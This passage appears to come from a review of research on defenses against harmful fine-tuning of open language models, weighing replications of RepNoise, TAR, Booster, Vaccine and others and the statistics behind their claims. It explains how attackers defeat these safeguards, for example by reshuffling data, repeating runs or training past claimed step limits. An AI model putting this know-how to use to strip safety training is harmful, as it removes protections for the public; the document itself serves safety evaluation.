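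One successful attack within the stated limits disproves a worst-case claim, so five runs could refute the claims for RepNoise and TAR. Five runs are too few, however, to measure how often the defenses fail. If one of the five runs broke a defense, the 95% Wilson interval for its failure rate would run from 4% to 62%. An attacker would need about 25 attempts on average to succeed at a 4% failure rate, and fewer than two at 62%.

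For RepNoise, Qi and colleagues report the average, lowest and highest scores but not the number of runs in which the defense failed. Their results show that an attacker can break the defense by repeating the original attack, but not how many attempts that usually takes.

### How the developers responded

Tamirisa and colleagues accepted several of the criticisms and revised their paper. They found that the data meant to preserve the model's harmless abilities contained a significant amount of the material TAR was supposed to remove. They cleaned the data, trained new models with the same method and released them as a second version. Qi and colleagues confirmed that changing the question format no longer raised this version's accuracy, but found that it had lost much of its general capability. The reruns in which TAR's accuracy passed 60% used the second version, so the contaminated data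 can't explain those failures.

Tamirisa and colleagues also fixed the seed fault and repeated one attack five times. They agreed that the outcome after 1,000 steps of fine-tuning varied with the order of the data, but the model's error on the hazardous material stayed high in all five runs up to 500 steps. They now limit their main claim to attacks of 500 steps and report averages over three seeds.

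The new claim is much narrower than the original claim of 5,000 steps, and the reruns do not directly contradict it, because Qi and colleagues fine-tuned TAR for 1,000 steps. Like a safe's rating, it specifies how much effort the defense should withstand. But the evidence for it still includes averages that can hide a single successful run, and an attacker who has the weights can continue past 500 steps.

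Rosati and colleagues acknowledged some of RepNoise's weaknesses in their original paper, including failures at higher learning rates, with more data and on harmful questions from another collection. They did not report the main result of the reruns, that RepNoise also failed at learning rates and data sizes from their own results table. Qi and colleagues received feedback on their manuscript from Domenic Rosati and three of TAR's developers, and say they checked their reimplementations with both original teams.

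In the Booster paper, Huang and colleagues call the failures of RepNoise and TAR "corner attack cases", meaning unusual conditions at the edge of what a defense has to handle. They argue that research on alignment-stage defenses should continue despite these failures. Li and colleagues suggest instead that alignment-stage defenses may share limits against attackers who adapt to them.

Shuffling the data is normal practice in fine-tuning, and the fixed order in the RepNoise test was less usual, so "corner case" describes the reruns with shuffled data poorly. The term fits better for a fine-tuning service, the setting for which Huang and colleagues designed Booster, because a customer there can't search through training settings. Even so, a customer who submits the same data several times may get several random orders.

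Qi and colleagues acknowledge that RepNoise and TAR may still raise an attacker's costs in some cases. The defense's failure rate, q, gives a rough measure of this benefit, since an attacker who repeats the same attack needs 1/q attempts on average to succeed. If a defense fails in 20% of runs, the attack costs about five times as much as it would if it worked every time. That may deter a casual misuser, but someone willing to pay for five runs will probably succeed.

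## Independent tests of many defenses

Qi and colleagues reran the tests of two defenses. In 2026, other groups tested larger sets of defenses, mostly with stronger attacks than the developers had used. They found none that reliably stopped an attacker who has the model's weights. Several defenses did work again when the test conditions were close to the original ones.

### TamperBench

Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench because developers had tested their defenses with different attacks and measures. They cite a review by Stephen Casper and colleagues, who found that developers often report resistance to thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning, while the best defense that outsiders tested withstood only several hundred.

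TamperBench has nine attacks: six use harmful fine-tuning, two fine-tune the model on ordinary text, and one leaves the weights unchanged and manipulates the model's internal representation of the prompt. For each combination of a model and a fine-tuning attack, the researchers ran 40 trials with different training settings, which an automatic search chose based on the results of earlier trials. They discarded every trial in which the model lost more than 10% of its MMLU-Pro score, because an attacker wants a model that still works, and reported the highest StrongREJECT score among the rest.

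They first tested 21 open models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. Sixteen had no added defense, and the other five were defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that the defenses' developers had released. At least one attack raised every model's score above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 to 8 billion weights averaged 0.82 to 0.85 over the malicious attacks.

Most of the released defenses made little difference. After malicious attacks, the undefended Llama model refused about 10% of harmful prompts. The CRL version and the versions with LAT and RR, two defenses that alter the model's internal representations during training, refused 9% to 13%. The CRL version did better after fine-tuning on ordinary text, with a score averaging 0.26 compared with 0.35 for the undefended model.

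The released TAR model refused 38% of harmful prompts after malicious attacks. Because a refusal scores 0, its average StrongREJECT score can't have been above 0.62, well below the undefended model's 0.85. However, it had lost much of its general capability before the attacks.

In *TAMPERTEST*, Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) also tested released models defended with LAT, RR and TAR. At regular intervals during an attack, they multiplied a model's error rate on hazardous biology questions by its accuracy on general questions, then averaged the results. A high score means that the model remains useful but lacks the hazardous knowledge. LAT scored 0.321, RR 0.297 and TAR 0.145, compared with 0.316 for an undefended Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. LAT's lead of 0.005 over the undefended model is far too small to mean anything, because each accuracy was measured on 100 questions and can have a standard error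 of up to 5 percentage points. Two smaller models with no added defense scored higher than all three defended ones.

### Seven defenses applied from scratch

In a separate experiment, Hossain and colleagues applied each of seven defenses themselves to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, using the default settings from the original papers where they could. The defenses were Booster, CRL, CTRL, SDD, T-Vaccine, TAR and RSN-Tune, which finds the parts of the network that respond to harmful requests and trains only those to refuse. The researchers then repeated the full search for the best attack.

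Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD left the average score over the malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended model's on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct but had no effect on the other two models. CTRL and T-Vaccine severely damaged the Llama models' general capability, but those models still scored at least 0.70 after the attacks.

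TAR's reduction of 0.06 is weak evidence for the defense. It appeared in one of three models, and the researchers report only one TAR version of each, so a lucky training run could explain it. The released TAR model had the same starting point but a different result, scoring at most 0.62, so testing one TAR model does not reliably predict how another will perform.

### Did the new versions of the defenses work?

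A defense that fails in someone else's hands may have failed because of a programming error or an unsuitable setting. Hossain and colleagues checked for this by testing each of their versions under milder or more familiar conditions:

| Defense | Result of the check | Difference from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Booster | StrongREJECT score fell from 0.18 to 0.03 on Llama-2-7B | None reported |
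| T-Vaccine | Harmful score of 7%, compared with 14.97% in the original paper | Most of the code copied from the original |
| TAR | Average StrongREJECT score of 0.717, compared with 0.760 without it | Code copied from the original |
| CTRL | StrongREJECT score fell from 0.58 to 0.37 | A tenth as many passes through the training data |
| SDD | Roughly matched the published pattern | Learning rate 40 times as high |
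| CRL | Success rate of jailbreak prompts fell from 15% to 5% | None reported |
| RSN-Tune | No improvement found | No improvement found with the original code either |

The Booster result is the clearest replication. If the researchers used all 313 StrongREJECT prompts, the drop from 0.18 to 0.03 is at least six standard errors, so the choice of prompts can't explain it. The relative reduction is 83%, close to the 75% that Huang and colleagues reported for the same base model with a different measure of harm. A simple coding error is therefore unlikely to explain Booster's later failure against the full attacks.

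T-Vaccine had a harmful score of about 7% in Hossain and colleagues' test, lower than the published 14.97%. Nearly all the harmful scores in *Targeted Vaccine* correspond to a whole number of answers out of 501, so 14.97% probably means 75 unsafe answers to 501 prompts. If Hossain and colleagues used about as many prompts, the 8-point difference is four standard errors, more than the choice of prompts would normally produce. But if each score also varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 4 points, a difference of 8 points is not unusual. The new test also had no undefended model for comparison, whereas the original paper reported a harmful score of 30.94% for its SFT baseline, so it is hard to know how much of the low score was due to T-Vaccine.

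The researchers had to change the settings of CTRL and SDD because CTRL's original number of training passes made the model forget too much and SDD had little effect at its published learning rate. These checks suggest that the ideas can work, but that the published settings don't transfer directly to another group's models and code.

RSN-Tune is a different case because the original code didn't work for Hossain and colleagues either. They tested it against ordinary fine-tuning, which it was designed to protect against, so the result casts doubt on the published claim. But they give no scores for this test, so RSN-Tune could still have a small benefit.

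CRL's developers intended it to resist jailbreak prompts and manipulation of internal representations, so its failure against harmful fine-tuning doesn't contradict their claims. Two of the developers, Samuel Simko and Zhijing Jin, also co-wrote TamperBench. They had good reason to apply CRL properly, which makes its poor result more convincing.

### A weaker attack

TamperBench's full attacks simulate an attacker who has the model's weights, but the developers of several defenses assumed the attacker would be a customer of a fine-tuning service. Hossain and colleagues therefore also ran a weaker attack, with a short training period and a small share of harmful examples.

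They searched for the settings of Booster and TAR that best resisted this attack, using a simplified version of TAR from the T-Vaccine code. They then searched again for the best attack against each tuned defense, so the final scores don't come from the attack used for tuning.

| Defense | Model | StrongREJECT score after the weaker attack |
|---|---|---|
| Booster | Qwen3-8B | From 0.56 to 0.07 |
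| Booster | Llama-3-8B | From 0.56 to 0.41 |
| TAR, simplified version | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | From 0.39 to 0.22 |

Booster was very effective on Qwen3-8B, a model that didn't exist when the method was published. It helped much less on Llama-3-8B, so a provider would need to test Booster on a new model before relying on it. These are three of six combinations of defense and model, and probably the most favorable ones. Against the full version of the attack, every combination scored at least 0.82, tuned or not.

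### Does keeping the best of 40 trials inflate the scores?

TamperBench chooses the best of 40 trials and reports its score from the same test, so chance must have raised its scores somewhat.

The size of the effect depends on how noisy the test is. Suppose 40 trials produce equally harmful models, and the random error in each score has a standard deviation of s. The highest score will then be about 2.2s above the true value on average. For a score near 0.80 on 313 prompts, s is at most about 0.023, so this effect inflates the highest score by at most about 0.05 on average. The real figure is probably smaller, because all 40 models answer the same prompts and because many trials use settings too poor to produce the highest score.

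An inflation of 0.05 can't explain TamperBench's main result. If a defense held the true score at 0.30 in every trial, the best of 40 would be about 0.36, and the defended models scored at least twice that. The undefended models went through the same search, so most of the inflation cancels when the two are compared. It could still obscure small differences such as TAR's 0.06. Averaging over several attacks doesn't remove the inflation, because every score in the average is too high.

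Some of the apparent inflation reflects a real difference, because one of the 40 models may be more harmful than another run with the same settings would be, and an attacker can keep that model. The rest is error from luck in the test itself, which researchers can remove by retesting the model that scored as most harmful on new prompts.

### Longer attacks on six defenses

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, tested whether defenses still work when an attacker keeps training. They applied six defenses (Vaccine, VAA, Booster, SDD, CTRAP and SAM-unlearning) to Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B. CTRAP trains a model to break down if someone fine-tunes it on harmful data. SAM-unlearning makes a model unlearn harmful answers in a way that small changes to the weights should not reverse.

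They attacked each of the 24 defended models with harmful data at three learning rates (72 runs), and attacked the undefended models in the same way. At 21 points during each run, the smaller of the two StrongREJECT graders scored the model's answers to 1,000 BeaverTails prompts.

All 72 runs left the model more harmful than it was at release. The StrongREJECT score rose by 0.372 on average, with increases ranging from 0.022 to 0.520. In most runs, the score began to rise about as early as it did for the undefended model.

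If a defense counts as broken whenever the model scores higher than it did at release, then a defense that prevented 90% of the damage would still count as a failure. Comparing defended models with undefended ones is more informative. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the highest learning rate, the six defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one at 0.528. The largest gap between a defended model and the undefended one, 0.013, is smaller than the standard error that the choice of prompts could produce, so there is no sign that any of the six defenses helped by the end of that attack.

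VAA on Zephyr-7B was the main exception. Its score never rose above 0.069 at any learning rate, although the defended model was less capable than the undefended one from the start. VAA did worse on other models. On Qwen3-8B at the highest learning rate, the score reached 0.363, then fell to 0.241 as the model's capability declined. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, VAA was one of the six defenses that made no visible difference.

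Zloczower and colleagues chose settings for Vaccine, VAA, SDD and SAM-unlearning by testing several configurations for safety and capability. For Booster and CTRAP, they used the last version saved before training stopped. They also adapted SAM-unlearning, which its developers had designed to remove hazardous biological knowledge, to harmful requests in general. A poor result in this new use would not contradict the original paper.

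### Why 72 runs are not 72 confirmations

The 72 runs have so much in common that they are much less informative than 72 independent flips of a fair coin, where getting all heads would rule out chance as an explanation.

There are only 24 defended models, each attacked three times. If one training run produced an unusually weak defense, it would affect all three attacks on that model. The 24 models come from only four starting models, and a weakness in one of those could affect all six defenses applied to it. Zloczower and colleagues also used the same attack data, seed and test prompts throughout. Qi and colleagues found that the order of the data could decide whether an attack on RepNoise or TAR succeeded, so an unusually effective order would have helped the attacker in all 72 runs.

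Statisticians describe this loss of information with an effective sample size, the number of independent results that would be equally informative:

n / [1 + (m − 1)r]

Here n is the number of runs, m is the number of runs in each related group, and r is the correlation between results in the same group. If the three attacks on each defended model have a correlation of 0.8, the 72 runs are equivalent to about 28 independent runs. If instead the 18 runs from each starting model have a correlation of 0.5, the 72 runs are equivalent to about eight. The real correlations are unknown, and the formula does not account for anything that all 72 runs share.

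In TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues compared models that had only been pretrained with versions trained further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. After malicious attacks, the further-trained version was less harmful at all four sizes of Qwen3 but more harmful at all three sizes of Llama-3. A researcher who tested only Qwen3 would have found the same result four times, even though it does not hold for Llama-3.

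Runs don't have to be independent to refute the claim that a particular model can withstand an attack, and the 72 runs provide many such refutations. They are much weaker evidence for general claims, such as that defenses of this kind typically allow a rise of 0.372 or that VAA is better than Booster. Zloczower and colleagues acknowledge that they used a single seed and that the three learning rates are not repeats of one experiment.

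### The same defense in a rival's paper

Papers on new defenses usually include older ones for comparison, and these comparisons are a further source of independent tests. They sometimes differ enormously from the original results. The following harmful scores are all for models fine-tuned on SST2 with 10% harmful data:

| Paper | Model | SFT baseline | Vaccine | RepNoise | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
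| Booster, Huang and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 33.7% | 28.3% | 32.1% | 8.3% |
| *Targeted Vaccine* | Llama-2-7B | 30.9% | 23.8% | 26.6% | Not tested |
| Booster, Huang and colleagues | Qwen2-7B | 25.5% | 16.8% | 33.9% | 1.6% |
| *Targeted Vaccine* | Qwen2-7B | 2.6% | 2.7% | 3.0% | Not tested |
| SBR, Lu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 68.7% | 61.4% | Not tested | 59.8% |
| Booster, Huang and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B | 64.3% | 45.0% | 63.6% | 11.2% |
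| SBR, Lu and colleagues | Gemma-1.1-7B | 71.2% | 65.7% | Not tested | 61.3% |

Booster has a harmful score of 1.6% on Qwen2-7B in its own paper and 59.8% on Qwen2.5-7B in the SBR paper. The models differ, and the attack was much more damaging in the second case, with a baseline of 68.7% instead of 25.5%. But the relative reduction in harmful score also fell, from 94% to 13%. The two Gemma results are easier to compare because their baselines are similar, at 64.3% and 71.2%. The relative reduction on Gemma was 83% in Booster's own paper and 14% in the SBR paper.

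The 59.8% may be a copying error, because Lu and colleagues report the same harmful score and fine-tune accuracy for Booster on Llama-3.1-8B. Three of Vaccine's four harmful scores are also identical for the two models, and the average given for Vaccine on Qwen2.5-7B matches its Llama scores rather than its Qwen scores. But the overall picture doesn't depend on the 59.8%, because Booster's harmful scores on Qwen2.5-7B range from 51.4% to 67.7% at the other three harmful ratios.

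Results can differ greatly even for the same model. With the same task, harmful ratio and amount of user data, the SFT baseline for Qwen2-7B scores 25.5% in the Booster paper and 2.6% in *Targeted Vaccine*. Tiansheng Huang is an author of both. The two teams used different amounts of safety data and different training settings. These differences apparently mattered a great deal for Qwen2-7B but very little for Llama-2-7B, where the baselines differ by only about one standard error. The 2.6% baseline also leaves almost nothing for a defense to improve. T-Vaccine scores 2.4%, one unsafe answer fewer than the baseline.

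### Tuning one's own method

Researchers who propose a defense benefit when it beats the alternatives. They can get that result without dishonesty by trying many settings for their own method and only the default settings for the others.

Lu and colleagues tried six strengths for SBR and ran Vaccine, Lisa and Booster with their official settings. This is a common and transparent choice, but official settings may not suit a new model, and Booster is very sensitive to its settings. In tests by Huang and colleagues, Booster's harmful score on Llama-2-7B rose to 77.2% when the added term had too much weight and to 72.4% when the simulated step was too large. Both are more than twice the score with no defense.

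Booster's own paper may have the same problem in the other direction. RepNoise's harmful score on Qwen2-7B was 33.9%, compared with 25.5% for the baseline. A defense may make a model less safe because it is a bad method or because it had the wrong settings.

Researchers who compare their own defense with an existing one can also end up testing a different method under the same name. According to Hossain and colleagues, the TAR version in the T-Vaccine code simulates an attack of only one training step, while the original simulates 64. If *Targeted Vaccine* used that version for its comparisons, it outperformed a much weaker defense than the original TAR.

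Light tuning is unlikely to explain all of Booster's poor results, because Booster also did poorly in the Panacea paper, which shares an author with the Booster paper. There was no competing defense to promote in either of the two large tests, although a benchmark paper may attract more attention if the defenses fail.

A good result for a defense is especially credible when it comes from a rival's paper, because the rival had no reason to produce it. Lu and colleagues found that Lisa lowered the harmful score from 68.7% to 28.6% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 67.8% to 52.5% on Llama-3.1-8B. They also found that Vaccine lowered the score by 5.5 to 7.3 points on three models, about as much as in the Vaccine and Booster papers.

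### Which findings others have reproduced

In the table below, "original conditions" means an attack similar to the one the developers used, even if the model was different. "Untested" means that none of the independent tests discussed here covers the finding.

| Finding | Status | Evidence from other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals | Replicated | Hossain and colleagues found an effective attack for all 21 models, and several other groups found the same effect |
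| Fine-tuning on ordinary data can also weaken refusals | Replicated | Fraser and colleagues and Hossain and colleagues both found it, though not for every model and dataset |
| Lisa lowers the harmful score when the provider controls fine-tuning | Replicated | Lu and colleagues found reductions of 12 to 40 points on three models |
| Booster greatly lowers harm | Only under the original conditions | It worked in a check on Llama-2-7B and against a weak attack on Qwen3-8B, but failed against stronger attacks in three studies |
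| Vaccine lowers the harmful score by several points | Only under the original conditions | Lu and colleagues found similar reductions, but Zloczower and colleagues found that longer attacks overcame it |
| T-Vaccine keeps the harmful score low | Only under the original conditions | A check gave 7%, but the defense failed against TamperBench's full attacks |
| SDD and CTRL reduce harm after fine-tuning | Only under the original conditions | Both worked in checks with changed settings and failed against the full attacks |
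| RepNoise resists the attacks in its own paper | Contradicted | Qi and colleagues reran them with shuffled data |
| TAR resists thousands of steps of fine-tuning | Contradicted | Qi and colleagues broke it within 1,000 steps |
| RSN-Tune protects against ordinary fine-tuning | Contradicted, on limited evidence | Hossain and colleagues found no benefit, even with the original code |
| VAA protects Zephyr-7B against long attacks | Untested | Zloczower and colleagues found this themselves, with one seed, and nobody has repeated it |
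| SBR, SpecDef, LoX, Antidote and Panacea work as published | Untested | None |

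## Low task accuracy and damaged models

Most papers on defenses claim that the defended model remains useful. Huang and colleagues, for example, write that Booster keeps fine-tune accuracy at the same level as other methods. Such a claim means little if accuracy was already so low that it could hardly fall, or if the task is so easy that even a damaged model does well. Low capability also distorts the safety results, because a model that can't write a competent answer gets a low harmful score whether or not it refuses.

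### Math accuracy near the floor

After fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the SFT baseline solved 15.2% of 1,000 test problems and the Booster model solved 17.1%. The 1.9-point gap is only 1.2 standard errors, and its 95% interval runs from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 5.1 for Booster.

A margin of about 3 points on each side is a fifth of the baseline's accuracy. If a defense removed a tenth of the model's math ability, accuracy would fall by only 1.5 points, and a test of this size would usually miss the drop. Training adds more uncertainty. Another table in the paper lists Booster's accuracy as 18.9%, probably with the same settings, and the two Booster results differ by almost as much as Booster and the baseline do.

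Stronger models make losses easier to see. Huang and colleagues repeated the GSM8K experiment on two of them, with 10% harmful data:

| Model | SFT baseline | Booster | RepNoise | Vaccine | Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 16.1% | 18.1% | 13.5% | 13.6% | 11.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 59.5% | 58.4% | 57.1% | 52.5% | 54.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 66.8% | 70.0% | 63.7% | 63.6% | 61.6% |

On Llama-2-7B, Vaccine's accuracy is 2.5 points (1.6 standard errors) below the baseline's. On Gemma-2-9B, it is 7.0 points (3.2 standard errors) below. Only the Gemma drop is statistically significant, although it is a smaller share of the baseline's accuracy (12%, compared with 16% for Llama).

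### Sentiment accuracy near the ceiling

On SST2 with 10% harmful data, all five methods have accuracies between 92.3% and 93.7%. SST2 has only two possible answers, and the user's data contain 900 SST2 examples, so a model can lose a lot of general ability and still do well. When the researchers fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B on SST2 instead of GSM8K, Vaccine's accuracy was only 0.8 points below the baseline's, less than one standard error, so a reader who saw only that result would conclude that Vaccine did not harm the model.

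When accuracy is near 100%, comparing errors is more helpful than comparing correct answers. The Llama-2-7B baseline mislabeled 60 of 872 sentences and the Booster model mislabeled 59. The 95% interval for the difference in accuracy runs from −2.3 to 2.5 percentage points, so Booster's true error rate could be a third higher than the baseline's.

On SST2, the SFT baseline falls far behind Booster only when the user's data contains no harmful examples. In that condition, the baseline labeled 81.5% of the sentences correctly, compared with 92.9% for Booster. This accounts for 86% of the 2.64-point average advantage that Huang and colleagues report for Booster across five harmful ratios. They suspect that the baseline had learned to refuse even harmless requests. If so, it can still recognize sentiment but sometimes refuses to answer, which the researchers could check by counting the refusals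 among its wrong answers.

### Non-inferiority tests

"No significant loss of accuracy" is a weak claim, because a small enough test will almost never find a significant loss. A non-inferiority test asks instead whether the data rule out a loss large enough to matter. Before seeing any results, the researchers choose a margin Δ, the largest loss they would accept. The defense passes if

(defense's accuracy − baseline's accuracy) − 1.96 × standard error > −Δ

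The left side is the lower end of the 95% interval for the difference.

Suppose the margin is a tenth of the baseline's accuracy, the same limit that Hossain and colleagues set for the damage an attack may do. For the GSM8K result of 15.2%, Δ is then 1.5 points:

| Defense | GSM8K accuracy | Difference from baseline | 95% interval | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booster | 17.1% | 1.9 | −1.3 to 5.1 | Yes |
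| RepNoise | 16.1% | 0.9 | −2.3 to 4.1 | No |
| Vaccine | 15.3% | 0.1 | −3.1 to 3.3 | No |
| Lisa | 12.0% | −3.2 | −6.2 to −0.2 | No |

Vaccine fails the test even though its accuracy is slightly above the baseline's, because the test can't rule out a loss of 3.1 points. Failing doesn't mean that Vaccine made the model worse. Lisa probably did make it worse, since the interval for its change in accuracy is entirely below zero.

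Booster passes narrowly and would have failed with a margin of 1 point. Researchers have to fix the margin before seeing the interval, because otherwise they could choose it to get either answer. Booster was also lucky to pass, since if its true accuracy were equal to the baseline's, it would pass a test of this size only about one time in six.

If the two true accuracies are both p, the number of problems needed for an 80% chance of passing is

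n = 7.85 × 2p(1 − p) / Δ²

The Llama-2-7B baseline requires about 8,800 problems per model, more than the roughly 8,500 in all of GSM8K. For Gemma-2-9B, with an accuracy of 59.5% and a margin of 6 points, about 1,070 are enough. A paired analysis of the saved answers would lower both numbers.

The stronger models also provide the best evidence for Booster's claim. The interval for Booster's difference from the baseline is −5.4 to 3.2 points on Gemma-2-9B and −0.9 to 7.3 on Qwen2-7B. With a margin of a tenth, Booster therefore passes on both models, while Vaccine fails on both. However, these intervals don't include the variation between training runs.

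A margin of a tenth would be far too large for SST2, because a defense could more than double the number of mislabeled sentences and still pass. With a margin of 2 points, Booster would narrowly fail on SST2.

Huang and colleagues also measured math accuracy before any user's fine-tuning, to check whether their method harms general reasoning. Gemma-2-9B scored 13.8% with ordinary safety training and 13.4% with Booster, and they conclude that Booster does no significant harm. But the model with ordinary safety training reached 59.5% after fine-tuning on math problems, so 13.8% is a poor measure of how well it can reason. If they used 1,000 problems here too, the confidence interval for the difference includes a loss of 3.4 points, about a quarter of the 13.8%.

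Hossain and colleagues found a much larger drop in accuracy. With its default settings, Booster lowered the MMLU-Pro score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 14 points, from about 45%. Tuning the settings reduced the loss to 8 points. They compared Booster with Meta's original model instead of an SFT baseline, so some of the loss may come from the additional safety training and not from the term that Booster adds.

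### Capability lost before any attack

Several other defenses have damaged models far more. Qi and colleagues measured the released TAR models on GSM8K and on MMLU, an older four-choice relative of MMLU-Pro. Zloczower and colleagues averaged the scores from four multiple-choice tests, with 600 questions in total. The last column of the table gives the share of the undefended model's accuracy above the guessing level that disappeared:

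| Defended model | Test | Without defense | With defense | Guessing | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR, second version | MMLU | 65.7% | 55.0% | 25% | 26% |
| TAR, second version | GSM8K | 74.4% | 4.8% | About 0% | 94% |
| TAR, released model in TamperBench | MMLU-Pro | About 45% | 18% | 10% | 77% |
| CTRL and T-Vaccine on Llama-3-8B models | MMLU-Pro | 38% to 46% | 7% to 9% | 10% | All |
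| VAA on Zephyr-7B | Average of four tests | 66.4% | 42.5% | Roughly 30% | About two thirds |

The first two rows describe the same model. For MMLU, Qi and colleagues compared only the probabilities the model gave to the letters A to D, so the model could score fairly well without being able to write a sentence. GSM8K requires a written solution, and the TAR model's solutions were often nonsense. When they asked it what microbiology is, it produced a string of unrelated word fragments in several languages. The first version of TAR scored even lower on GSM8K, at 1.5%.

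This damage makes TAR's success at removing hazardous knowledge harder to interpret. A model that answers every biology question with nonsense would also score at chance on WMDP, which tests for that knowledge. TAR's MMLU score shows that the model was not broken on every subject, but the second version gave garbled answers to harmless biology questions.

VAA's low StrongREJECT scores on Zephyr-7B are hard to interpret because the model's capability was only 0.425 before the attack, compared with 0.664 without the defense. The harshest attack lowered it slightly further, to 0.378. The defense may have preserved the model's refusals, or it may have left the model unable to write useful answers of any kind. In either case, users would get a much weaker model even if nobody attacked it.

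A loss of capability can also lower a model's StrongREJECT score during an attack. VAA's score on Qwen3-8B fell late in the attack, probably because the model's answers had become worse rather than because it had partly returned to safety. By then its capability had dropped from 0.455 to 0.255, about what guessing would give.

A paper should report utility for the original model, the defended model before any attack, and the defended model after the attack. Measuring the defended model only before the attack is not enough, because the attack can change its utility. For example, the harshest attack on Llama-2-7B defended with Vaccine made the model both more capable and more harmful. Its capability score rose from 0.451 to 0.537, and its StrongREJECT score rose from 0.013 to 0.393.

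### When damaged models score as harmful

Damage doesn't reliably lower a model's harmful score. The original model answered 22.2% of the general harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, while the first TAR model answered 58.3% and the second answered 32.2%. Qi and colleagues suggest that training with TAR undid some of the model's earlier refusal training.

The Llama models that CTRL and T-Vaccine damaged also became harmful under attack, so their users would have lost capability and gained little or no safety. The models' StrongREJECT scores of at least 0.70 call for some caution, because StrongREJECT measures whether an answer is specific and convincing, not whether it is correct. When Hossain and colleagues ignored utility and looked only for the highest StrongREJECT score, the attack they found on Qwen3-8B cut its MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. They doubt that such a model would be much help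 to a real attacker.

The usual rule excludes attacks that lower a model's task accuracy by more than a tenth of its starting value. This works for a model that starts at 45%, where a tenth is 25 of the 560 questions. For a model that starts at 8%, a tenth is four or five questions, which is less than one standard error. The rule therefore can't distinguish attacks that damaged the CTRL and T-Vaccine models further from attacks that didn't.

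### Chance level and answer format

A reader can't interpret a multiple-choice score without knowing what score guessing would give. With ten options and 560 questions, a model that guesses will usually score between 7.5% and 12.5%. A score of 7% is slightly below that range, which normally means some replies contained no valid answer.

In 22% of its replies to MMLU-Pro questions, the released TAR model wrote out one of the options without the letter the instructions asked for, and the scoring program counted those replies as wrong. When Hossain and colleagues had a language model grade the same replies, the score rose from 18% to 24%. So the answer format explains 6 points of the 27-point loss, and the other 21 points are a real loss of capability. For nearly all the other models, the two grading methods gave almost the same results.

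With CTRL, Llama-3-8B-Instruct kept repeating the answer to one of the worked examples in the prompt. The researchers removed the examples to check whether the test format was causing this. The score was still 8%, and the model often repeated a single word or the list of options. They then trained the original model on the same datasets without CTRL's rewriting step, and it scored only 3%. The training data or settings are therefore a more likely cause of the damage than the idea behind CTRL.

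T-Vaccine's model also copied worked examples, and without them it refused many ordinary questions and got others wrong. The T-Vaccine paper measured usefulness only after fine-tuning on a user's task, which can hide such damage because the fine-tuning teaches the model that task again.

### Defenses that are meant to destroy the model

Some defenses are designed to make the model collapse after harmful fine-tuning. Zloczower and colleagues call these self-destruction defenses and include SDD, CTRAP and SEAM among them. SEAM trains the model so that weight changes that improve its harmful answers also worsen its performance on ordinary tasks. An attacker wants a model that is both harmful and capable, so removing the capability defeats the attack as effectively as a refusal would.

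*CTRAP* (2025) reports very low harmful scores on Qwen2-7B with harmful ratios from 5% to 25%, and explains them as likely due to the model's collapse into nonsense. In its sample answers, the CTRAP model responds to a sensitive question with meaningless text, while models with other defenses give harmful answers. CTRAP is designed to cause this collapse, so it would be unfair to count the nonsense against it.

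A self-destruction defense should not reduce the model's capability before any attack, or make it collapse after ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data, either. A test of such a defense therefore has to include both conditions as well as the attack. On a fine-tuning service, a customer who accidentally uploads a few harmful examples may also get back a broken model.

CTRAP did not make Zephyr-7B collapse as intended. In the harshest attack by Zloczower and colleagues, the StrongREJECT score rose from 0.028 to 0.521 while capability fell from 0.574 to 0.501, so the attacker got a harmful model that kept most of its ability. The undefended model started at 0.664, which means the defense had reduced capability more (9.0 points) than the attack did (7.3 points).

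### Separating refusals from broken answers

A low harmful score can come from refusals, harmless replies, weak attempts to comply or gibberish. The separate ratings behind a StrongREJECT score can distinguish some of these. After malicious attacks, the smallest Qwen3 base model averaged 0.76 on StrongREJECT and the 8-billion-parameter base model averaged 0.84. Their refusal rates were almost the same, at 12% and 10%, so most of the difference in score comes from the smaller model's less specific and less convincing answers, and there is little sign that it is safer. The released TAR model, by contrast, still refused far more often than the undefended model after malicious attacks, so at least part of its lower score comes from refusals.

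A refusal rate alone can't distinguish gibberish from harmless replies. Hossain and colleagues read ten answers from each of several models before and after an attack. Before the attack, Qwen3-4B refused five of the ten harmful prompts and gave incoherent replies to the other five. All ten would have counted as equally safe under a harmful score. The sample is tiny, but it shows that a safe-looking score can include incoherent replies as well as refusals.

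Automatic checks can miss broken text. Qi and colleagues used perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to another language model. For answers to harmless biology questions, it rose from 3.8 for the original model to 16.4 for the second version of TAR. Repetitive text, however, is easy to predict and can have a very low perplexity. With one prompt format, the first version of TAR scored 2.4 and the original model 5.8, but the lower score does not mean that TAR wrote better answers.

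Keyword scores can rate a refusal as more harmful than a dangerous answer. Akram and colleagues used a score that adds points for words related to harm, and they point out that a polite refusal containing "harmful", "illegal" and "address" scores 30, while a dangerous answer with none of the listed words scores 0. A successful attack can therefore lower the score, because the model stops refusing. Researchers can avoid this problem by sorting a few hundred of the answers they have already collected for the harmful score into refusals, coherent harmless replies, coherent harmful replies and incoherent text.

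## What carries over from 7B models to frontier systems

Nearly every result so far comes from models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Frontier systems, the most capable products of the leading AI companies, are much larger and have safeguards that these smaller models lack. There is good evidence that harmful fine-tuning weakens large models too, but much less that any particular defense works on them, and almost none on whether the best defense for a small model is also best for a large one.

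### Large models are vulnerable too

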